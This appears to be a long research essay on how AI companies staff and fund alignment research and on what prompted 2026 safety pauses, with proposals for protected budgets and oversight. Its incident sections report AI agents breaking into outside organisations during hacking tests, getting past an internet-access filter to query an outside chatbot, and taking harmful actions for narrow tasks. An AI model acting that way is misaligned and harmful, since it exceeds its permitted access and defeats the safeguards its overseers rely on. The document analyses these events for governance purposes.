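Shah points out that DeepMind's founders were interested in AGI safety in 2010, when an association with it hurt a researcher's prospects. He uses this to rebut the suspicion that AI companies fund safety teams mainly for show. Their early interest is a good explanation of why DeepMind started a safety team, but it explains less well why Google kept paying for one after refusing the founders the independence they wanted.

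The team also cost little by Google's standards. In 2025 Shah was unsure whether Google had spent more on the team than the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had spent on technical AGI safety. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so executives had almost nothing to gain by cutting a few dozen researchers.

Google DeepMind's safety team led the writing of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which applies to many Google products and sets out how the company tests for severe risks and responds to them. The team also helped add probes to Gemini's systems. Probes are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal activity. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future risks. It now develops some alignment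 methods with the Gemini teams because it thinks current models resemble the ones that may soon speed up AI research.

That is a scientific reason, but the change probably also protects the team, since a product group that depends on alignment researchers has a reason to defend them. However, urgent product work may leave less time for problems that today's models do not have. Shah and Farquhar say the team still studies how people could supervise AI systems more capable than they are, including by having AI systems debate one another.

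The protection the team had from DeepMind's founders has since weakened. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, another cofounder, stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and reports to Pichai. Three unnamed engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputes this and says DeepMind will keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

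One of the engineers also said that Google tends to respond to poor performance with a large reorganisation that shifts compute and priorities. By then, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release dates. Nolan's sources did not mention any cut to alignment research, but the pressure to catch up gives managers a reason to want the chips and engineers assigned to it.

DeepMind's safety staff had money and compute but not much say in company policy. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June after months of arguing against the deal internally, including trying to win over Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

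### Meta: one shareholder and several reorganisations

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has about 60% of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. The other shareholders cannot outvote him in electing directors, so he can have the final say on safety staffing.

Meta set up its Responsible AI team in 2019. The team worked on harms such as algorithms that treat groups of users unfairly, and did relatively little alignment research. Business Insider reported in 2023 that layoffs had shrunk the team badly and that it had to negotiate at length with other groups before it could change anything. That November, The Information reported that Meta had split up the team. Most members moved to the generative AI product group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

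The move could have brought these people closer to the models, as Chen later argued about the merger at OpenAI. But the team, which already had little authority, lost the only manager whose main job was to request staff for it.

In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of the privacy and social risks of new features. Human reviewers had previously had to approve changes. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still assess new and complicated ones. In October 2025, according to Business Insider, Meta told staff in its risk organisation that it was cutting jobs there because automation had taken over some of their work.

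These reviews mostly concern products such as Instagram, so the cuts are weak evidence about alignment research, but they affect how easily anyone at Meta can delay a launch. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, calls for Meta to stop developing a model if its cyber, chemical or biological risks are critical and Meta cannot reduce them. Meta's executives decide whether a model has reached that point.

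### Microsoft: a closed team and a larger total

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. Its largest investors are fund managers that each hold a few per cent of the votes. A board committee oversees responsible AI, along with environmental and social policy.

In March 2023 Platformer reported that Microsoft had dismissed its whole ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The team had about 30 people in 2020 and helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. A reorganisation in October 2022 had already reduced it to about seven. According to Platformer, a Microsoft vice president told the team at the time that top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

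Members had also warned that an image generator could harm artists' livelihoods, and suggested blocking users from entering the names of living artists. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft had not adopted this suggestion before it began testing the product with the public.

Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and the specialists in its product teams. It reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI in May 2023 and more than 400 a year later, of whom only about half did so full time. The total rose after the closure, but someone who checks compliance one day a week cannot replace a full-time designer who argues with a product team. The figures also do not include a separate count of people doing alignment research.

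Microsoft needed less alignment research of its own while it relied mainly on OpenAI's models. That began to change in November 2025, when Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI and a cofounder of DeepMind, formed a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence. He wrote that such systems must stay under human control and said the next month that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might run away from it. He did not say how many alignment researchers the team would employ, and that number can't be inferred from Microsoft's count of responsible AI staff.

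### xAI: a worried founder and very few staff

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, as a public benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in 2025 that the company had given up that status by May 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, so he kept control of xAI.

That month, The Washington Post reported that xAI had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025, according to people who knew the company. In January, CNN had reported that three people with safety duties had recently left: Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety work in post-training; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. They left before a scandal in which users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, though CNN did not establish that the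 departures caused it.

A former employee told The Verge in February 2026 that safety was a dead organisation at xAI, and another said that Musk regarded safety measures as a kind of censorship. Both were anonymous, and former employees may be unusually critical. But Musk did not dispute that xAI lacked a separate safety department when he replied publicly that safety was everyone's job there.

Making everyone responsible can work if a company also has clear standards and someone who enforces them. The risk management framework that xAI published in August 2025 set a low standard for honesty. The company could release a model that lied in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie. With two or three people, xAI could run tests like this, but it could hardly have carried out a research programme to make Grok more honest.

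### What four cases can show about ownership

Founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, but safety teams fared differently under them. DeepMind's alignment team nearly doubled in 2023 and 2024, Meta split up its Responsible AI team, and xAI barely had a safety team. Microsoft, where no one holds a majority of the votes, closed one team but reported that its total responsible AI staff had grown.

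Wealth alone does not protect a safety team either, since Meta and Microsoft were very profitable when they made their cuts. A profitable parent company can easily afford alignment research, but it can just as easily afford to forgo the revenue that safer products might bring.

Founders' opinions about AI risk affect how much support safety teams get, but they are a less reliable guide than DeepMind's history suggests. Musk had warned about dangerous AI for about a decade and helped start OpenAI partly because he distrusted Google's control of DeepMind, yet xAI did not have one of the larger safety teams for its size. At DeepMind, Legg and Hassabis acted on their concern by hiring specialists early and keeping a team for them for years.

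The companies also needed different things from their staff. Microsoft was mostly putting another company's models into its products, and Meta's team worked more on fairness than on alignment. Both made their cuts during large general layoffs, so determining whether safety work lost more than its share would require figures for other teams of similar size. Four companies with so many differences between them are too few to isolate the effect of ownership.

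It is also unclear how much a special mandate would have helped. OpenAI's Foundation has one, but there is no public sign that its safety committee had to approve the July 2026 merger. Google DeepMind will allow a clearer comparison over the next few years, because the head of the laboratory has changed while Alphabet's ownership has stayed the same. If the alignment team keeps its people and chips under Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's support probably mattered less than the team's low cost and usefulness to Google.

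## What makes executives move people and compute to safety?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both moved people and compute to safety work and postponed training runs. That summer and autumn, models broke into other companies' systems, a researcher resigned in protest, and OpenAI found that a new model might have passed a danger threshold in its own rules. So much happened that the order of events fits almost any explanation. Measures the companies took that fit only one of these causes help separate them. This evidence is strongest for incidents and for rules that make further training depend on safety work.

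### Incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI writes that it immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, and decided case by case which workloads could resume. The incident clearly caused this first response, which was immediate and addressed the weakness the agents had exploited.

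The cause of the larger slowdown in August is less clear. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company similarly describes a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable. OpenAI has a reason to prefer this account, because it makes the pause look like foresight. But in its own post, OpenAI attributes the changes to two developments, the incident and the evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

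During the two-week pause, OpenAI hardened its research environments, attacked them to find weak points and extended its monitoring. Holding back the largest run did more for alignment than the pause did, because OpenAI used the time for smaller training runs and evaluations that could provide more evidence of aligned behaviour. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold.

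OpenAI gave safety and alignment workloads priority in its move to secure environments. This is the clearest case of the company putting alignment researchers ahead of other users of its machines, but the priority lasts only until the other workloads have moved too.

OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts the pause followed an incident, as the earlier pause did, which strengthens the evidence that incidents prompt executives to act.

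Incidents alone may not be enough to prompt this reaction. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Google, Meta and Anthropic. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's list includes no pause at Google. Public attention may therefore matter as much as the incident, although Google could have made changes without announcing them.

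On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the company's own incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. By then, Anthropic had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

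Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that month. These engineers could fix insecure systems, the first part of its diagnosis, but the move does much less for the alignment problems, which call for changes to training. An incident can therefore lead a company to add many safety staff without adding anyone to alignment research.

### Permission to continue training

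Unlike an incident, which gives managers a reason to act once, a rule can give them a reason before every training run. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development when a model reached the "critical" level. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached this level in hacking and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools.

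These measures are fairly good evidence that the rule affected what executives did. They applied specifically to Astra, the model that had triggered the rule, and they came when OpenAI determined that it had. The Hugging Face incident cannot fully explain them, because Astra was not involved in it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided when Astra had met it. After the events of July, OpenAI's leaders might have slowed Astra even without a framework.

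Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted, when OpenAI slowed its work in August, that Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. Anthropic delayed a training run that autumn anyway, so a company can accept a delay without a published pledge. A pledge may still make a delay more likely or earlier.

Anthropic's delay also depended on a safety standard, but the company had only just adopted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces chief executive Dario Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models would require better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then.

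Such a condition gives managers who want to train a bigger model a reason to give alignment researchers chips, as did the pledge that Anthropic abandoned. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so in principle its managers always have this reason.

However, the benefit depends on what the condition requires and who decides whether the company has met it. Neither company has published a measurable standard for alignment that would have kept these runs on hold. Progress on security is easier to show because engineers can count the flaws they have fixed. If the condition combines alignment with security, executives under pressure to start a run may put most of the extra people on security and accept modest progress on alignment.

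### Leaders' convictions

Anthropic's delay is the best recent evidence that leaders' convictions influence these decisions, because Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016 and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He had also publicly called for slower development in September.

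But Amodei has held this belief for ten years, so it cannot by itself explain a delay in November 2026. He was also chief executive in February, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Something else must have changed since then, possibly the speed of development. METR, which had seen internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. A leader who already worried about losing control would probably take such news more seriously, so Amodei's conviction may have decided how Anthropic responded.

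The same conviction can also lead executives to move resources away from safety. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he argues that people who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing forward as desirable. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed for any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind.

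Zarkesh is one former employee, and he left before the delay, a kind of decision he thought the company was reluctant to make. His argument still matters for budgets, because an executive who sincerely cares about safety could refuse an alignment team's request for chips if winning the race seemed the best way to make AI safe. An executive's concern about safety is therefore a poor predictor of what alignment research receives, unless one also knows what the executive thinks a delay would put at risk.

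thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its hand in ways outsiders cannot see. To credit the November delay to conviction, one would want to know whether executives had a convenient alternative and turned it down. Amodei's essay is strong evidence of what he wants people to believe about the decision, but it is his own account.

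### How many people went to alignment research?

Along with the delay, Amodei announced that dozens of technical employees had already moved and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

| Announced | People | Where they came from | Where they went | Number in alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
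| August 2026 | About 150 | Product engineering | Security, reliability and privacy | None reported |
| November 2026, already moved | Dozens | Mainly reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Not disclosed |
| November 2026, still moving | More than 100 | Not disclosed in full | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | Not disclosed |

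If nobody moved twice, the three groups make up roughly 5% of Anthropic's 5,300 or so employees. That is a large change for a few months, but it covers safety work as a whole. If the two groups announced in November include 140 people and divide equally among the four kinds of work, alignment would receive 35 people, more than OpenAI's entire Superalignment team had. If most of the 140 went to security, alignment might receive ten.

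The projects Mathur describes lean towards security. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. For alignment, it is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data. Before using a major new algorithm in training, it also assesses whether the algorithm would make models harder to monitor. The reinforcement learning and pretraining teams should be well suited to this alignment work, since they know how the company trains its models.

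Another measure helps alignment researchers more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that improves later models' capabilities. The wait does not apply to alignment, safety or security work once the company has cleared the model for internal use, so alignment researchers could have the newest model up to two weeks before capabilities researchers can use it for their main work. Anthropic calls this an experiment and says it may lengthen the wait.

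### Competition

In December 2025, as Google's models were catching up, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and gave competition as the reason. According to news reports of his memo, he told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and to postpone other projects, including advertising and AI agents for shopping and health. The postponed projects named in the reports were products, and no public document shows that the memo moved people or chips away from alignment research.

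OpenAI broke up its Mission Alignment team about two months after the memo. The memo may have led to the breakup, but the timing is weak evidence of that because such a small team was not competing for much compute. Project rankings from before and after the memo would be much better evidence.

Competition also gives executives an argument against pausing for safety work. Futurism reports Anthropic's view that if one company paused alone, its safety research would become outdated as others built more powerful models. This worry is reasonable for experiments on frontier models but applies much less to theory.

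Rivals can push each other towards safety too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and says it works partly through recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He gives no figures, but a public example from September gives him some support. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

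Such imitation is easier when the practice is cheap. Office space and laptops for a few evaluators cost little compared with a training run, though a company may give up more by sharing confidential information with them. A stronger example of a race to the top would be one company publishing a large compute budget for alignment and another matching it.

Weaker competition may have made Anthropic's delay easier. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggests that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its safety problems that autumn, and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay reduces a company's lead less if a competitor has just lost several weeks. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a commenter's inference about Anthropic's motives.

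### Pressure from staff

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could defeat a board by threatening to leave together. In 2026 staff pressed for more caution, but on a much smaller scale. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July. Axios reported that by 19 August all the frontier companies were using the word "pacing" and had joined in signing a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Executives can adopt a shared slogan without giving anything up, and the July letter and the Hugging Face attack were too close in time to separate their effects on OpenAI's August pause.

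Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September received more attention. He announced it on X and called for a pause in development to keep superhuman systems from escaping their makers' control. Within days Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI development should slow down. The Los Angeles Times describes this consensus as coming after Coxon's warning.

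Company leaders made their September statements after Coxon resigned, but those statements fit poorly with what Coxon wanted, which was a pause. Amodei has rejected one as both infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's two-week pause and Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers came before the resignation, so it cannot have caused them. At most, the resignation affected the timing of the September statements and perhaps made a later delay easier to defend. The Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the companies saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to draw attention to their own safety efforts.

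*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. They said that by late November, many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

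Publishing these complaints on 24 November did not cause Anthropic's delay, because a company spokesperson mentioned the delay in the same article. The debates behind the complaints could have contributed, since those must have started earlier. Anthropic's alignment lead had warned publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". A manager in his position can presumably argue directly to executives for people and chips, but there is no record of what he asked for or how they answered. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

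Staff pressure is the least well-documented of the five causes, but it is not necessarily the weakest. Much of it happens in meetings, and executives who want to appear in control have little reason to credit it afterwards.

### How much did the delays cost?

A sceptic can point out that the pauses were short, reported only by the companies themselves, and timed to the companies' advantage. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told the Associated Press in September that the calls for caution seemed meant to please investors before the companies' share offerings and to prepare for political change after the US midterm elections. He thought they could also keep out smaller competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, feared that the calls for caution would use up the political will for stronger action.

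The share offerings explain some of these events better than others. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the offering, although its earlier warnings may have helped. The midterms were also over by then, so the announcement could not have influenced them. But Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that it came shortly before the balance of power changed in Washington, and it accompanied Amodei's proposals for legislation. Anthropic may therefore have had a political motive, though that would not rule out a real change.

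It is harder to rule out that the delay was part of Anthropic's normal schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now use its chips for the later stages of training. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay because it would be such a serious deception. That may be true of an outright lie, but an honest delay could also free chips for other capabilities work. Anthropic has not said what it will run on the chips it would have used for pretraining.

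The usual reply to sceptics is that delays cost money. Altman said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have "significant costs", and OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to frontier research from its new security requirements. Neither Altman nor Amodei gave an amount. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have increased revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost around $780 million. That is a lot to spend on a symbolic delay, though the 10% is an assumption and Anthropic could recover some of the time later.

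Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. WSOC-TV reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Many things can move a share price in one day, so the rise does not show that the delay was good for business, but executives will have noticed that the shares did not collapse.

The delay probably slowed AI progress by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model of AI development to estimate that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. But if Anthropic kept the 14-day waiting period throughout the period of rapid automation, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. A delay can be expensive for the company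 and still give alignment researchers little extra time before more dangerous systems arrive.

### Signs of a lasting shift

The first opportunity to check comes in January 2027. If Anthropic starts pretraining then, it could publish the alignment standard it had set, its test results and what would have made it wait longer. An extension would be stronger evidence, particularly if OpenAI or Google had released a better model in the meantime. If Anthropic started on schedule and published no results, outsiders couldn't tell whether the alignment work had succeeded or whether Anthropic would have started anyway.

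Staff numbers will take longer to interpret. Moving 100 people to safety changes little if the teams they left hire 100 replacements and the safety teams stop hiring. Outsiders would need to know how many people worked on alignment research, not counting security, before the move and after the next major release. It would also help to know whether the senior leaders who moved have gone back to their old teams.

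Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of research compute comes from a week in July, before the staff moves and the delay. If the company measures a week in mid-2027 the same way, a higher share would suggest that the new safety staff also received compute. A measurement during the delay would be less useful, because with no large pretraining run under way, safety's share could rise even if its teams received no more compute.

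Requirements that apply to every training run are more likely to last than a pause, which ends by design. Each time OpenAI trains a capable model, it has to spend resources on expanded monitoring, and its managers have to find evidence of alignment. But companies can quietly relax such requirements. The promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access dates only from September, and thezvi already thinks neither company has fully kept it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Those evaluators are also best placed to see whether the companies keep staff and chips where they said they would.

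## Which rules could secure resources for alignment research?

In 2026 executives moved people and compute to safety work on their own authority, and they can move them back the same way. A rule could make that reversal harder by fixing an amount in advance, giving someone else control of it, or delaying the next training run until the research is done. Companies could adopt many such rules immediately. Others need a law, and most existing laws deal with what companies disclose.

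### A budget that other managers cannot cut

The Superalignment team had to ask executives for its chips every quarter, and those executives had other uses for them. With a ring-fenced budget, the board would instead set a yearly amount for alignment research, and the head of alignment would spend it. Research leaders who wanted to cut the amount during the year would have to give the board their reasons in writing.

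Executives could still weaken such a budget without reducing the total. They could delay approval of new hires, leaving money unspent, or supply old chips on which other teams' jobs take priority. They could also charge the budget for work that the company has to do anyway. If alignment has 10 units of compute and the tests before each release use 4, the researchers have 6 left, although the accounts still show 10. The budget therefore has to specify which work it does not cover.

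A rule that protects compute for alignment research should also cover salaries. Rohin Shah said that his alignment team at Google DeepMind needed people more than chips, and a team like his would gain little from protected compute during a hiring freeze. A company could let the head of alignment exchange chips for staff positions at a fixed internal rate.

A more basic objection is that colleagues may ignore a team that never needs anything from them. Alignment researchers with a secure budget could spend years on methods that the people training the models never use. But the company can protect the team's budget and still have its researchers work beside the training teams.

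### A compute promise that outsiders could check

OpenAI's 2023 promise left open most of the terms that would have let anyone check it. A company that wanted outsiders to check its promise could publish something like this:

> From 2027 through 2030, the company will give alignment research at least 10% of all the compute it uses in each calendar quarter, including rented compute and compute that serves customers. It will measure compute in chip-hours, adjusted for each chip's speed, and will supply chips as new as those that train its largest models. Alignment research means projects whose main purpose is to make models do what their developers intend and remain responsive to human oversight. Monitoring, misuse prevention, security and routine pre-release tests do not count. The head of alignment receives the compute and decides how to use it. If the head lends some to other teams, the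 company must return the same percentage of its total compute within a year. Independent directors will choose and pay an outside auditor, who will compare the company's records with its suppliers' bills, examine a random sample of projects, and publish the results within 60 days of the end of each quarter. After a shortfall, the company will not start a larger training run until it has made up the difference.

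The 10% is a placeholder. It applies to all compute because a company that promised a share of its research compute could reduce the amount by reclassifying experiments as product work. Chips that appear on a supplier's bill would be harder to hide. But the company would have to give alignment researchers more compute whenever customers used its products more, so it would probably insist on a lower percentage.

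When a company borrows compute from its alignment researchers, it has to repay the loan as a percentage of its total compute, because that total is growing. Suppose the company uses 100 units in a quarter, and alignment researchers lend out 4 of their 10. A year later, the company uses 300 units. Returning 4 units would take only 1.3% of its compute, whereas a 4% repayment would be 12 units. The larger repayment should discourage managers from routinely borrowing from alignment.

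Any quota gives managers a reason to relabel work. A manager who has reached 7% can probably add another 3% by relabeling projects that make a model follow instructions better. The random sample that Dean and Larsen propose would let an auditor catch the blatant cases. If the auditor judged that a fifth of the sampled compute was mislabeled, a company that reported 10% could claim only 8%.

The auditor would still have to judge the main purpose of work that serves both alignment and capabilities. A stricter definition would exclude any project that also improves capabilities, but researchers might then avoid the practical methods that companies are most likely to adopt. Tolerating some relabelling of capabilities work as alignment research is probably better than losing research that people would use.

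### NASA after the Columbia accident

NASA offers a precedent for funding safety staff separately. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts aboard. Foam from its fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board found that NASA's safety staff depended for funding on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

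The board proposed an independent engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. The board also wanted headquarters to take direct charge of the shuttle's safety staff and give them their own resources.

NASA followed much of this advice. It opened an engineering and safety centre to investigate problems independently of the programmes. It also set up a version of the authority, but later moved much of that role to its field centres. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off again. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged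 the shuttle, and Discovery returned safely. Officials outside the shuttle programme could therefore object on the record, but the administrator still made the final decision.

The shuttle flew 22 missions after the loss of Columbia without another fatal accident. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because it had also flown 87 missions without one between the Challenger disaster of 1986 and the loss of Columbia.

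An AI company could not simply copy NASA's solution. NASA's headquarters could act as a neutral source of funding because it ran many programmes besides the shuttle. In an AI company, the chief executive usually wants the launch as much as the head of research does, so independent funding would have to come from the board. The precedent also concerns people who check others' work, so it supports separate funding for evaluators more strongly than for alignment researchers, who mainly try to improve how the company trains its models.

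### Someone who answers to the board

A company could also give its head of safety a second reporting line, to the board. At OpenAI, the head of safety systems answers to research managers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject what its Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the board's safety committee oversees those decisions. A head of safety who met directors without other executives present could tell them about a refused request for chips before the refusal caused a problem.

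This would do little good if the chief executive alone decided the person's pay and future at the company. The committee would need to approve the person's appointment, salary and any dismissal. Even then, a chief executive could propose a candidate who dislikes conflict, and a head of safety who often complained to the board might find colleagues less helpful.

Internal auditors are further removed from these pressures because they do not run any of the work they check. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) explains that an internal audit team examines whether a company's risk management works, is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board. Schuett argues that the team could give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. At the time, no frontier developer seemed to have such a team.

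Internal auditors could check whether the alignment team receives the compute the board promised. They could ask how many chip-hours the team requested, how many it received and who refused the rest.

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical questions such as how much technical information auditors need, how often they should work, and whether to bring in outsiders, who may be more independent but put secrets at greater risk. Checking compute is one of the easier tasks, since an auditor can count chip-hours without understanding every experiment, but judging whether those hours produced useful research is much harder.

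### Codes and laws

According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the people who manage systemic risks the staff, money, information and computing resources they need. Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most capable models.

But the code sets no minimum, and a risk manager need not be an alignment researcher. A company could probably comply by paying for good tests and monitoring while doing no long-term alignment research. The code is also optional, and Meta declined to sign it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

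Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models by demanding information, access to models or a recall. It could presumably ask a company that follows the code how it divides compute between risk management and everything else. The Commission would then have figures that companies rarely publish, but no number to compare them with.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, but the law does not require them to devote any staff or compute to safety. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that both states require safety frameworks and system cards, and proposes adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

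SB 53 could still help enforce a company's own promise. A large developer that does not follow its published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company wrote the sample commitment into that framework, California could fine it for withholding the chips. The fine would be small compared with the value of the compute. The company could also drop the commitment, but it would have to publish the new framework and a justification for the change.

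Companies have a reason to avoid this, and they already keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. thezvi sees this as evidence that Anthropic will prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

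The White House accord of 29 September 2026 would change companies' internal organisation more than the state laws do, if the companies kept to it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Companies are to put technical controls on their models, empower an internal team to check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have the internal team and the outside reviewer report to an independent board committee. These measures come close to providing the second reporting line and the internal auditors that safety staff at most companies lack.

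But the accord sets no budget for the internal team, so a company could satisfy the wording with five people and very little compute. The accord is also voluntary, and Business Standard notes that it neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Microsoft is not among the six signatories.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can find out things that a company's own staff are reluctant to tell the board. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping this promise, at least with METR.

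| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader test of monitoring still under discussion |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without OpenAI noticing | Four months, and OpenAI approves which staff it may speak to |
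| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that are only for internal use |
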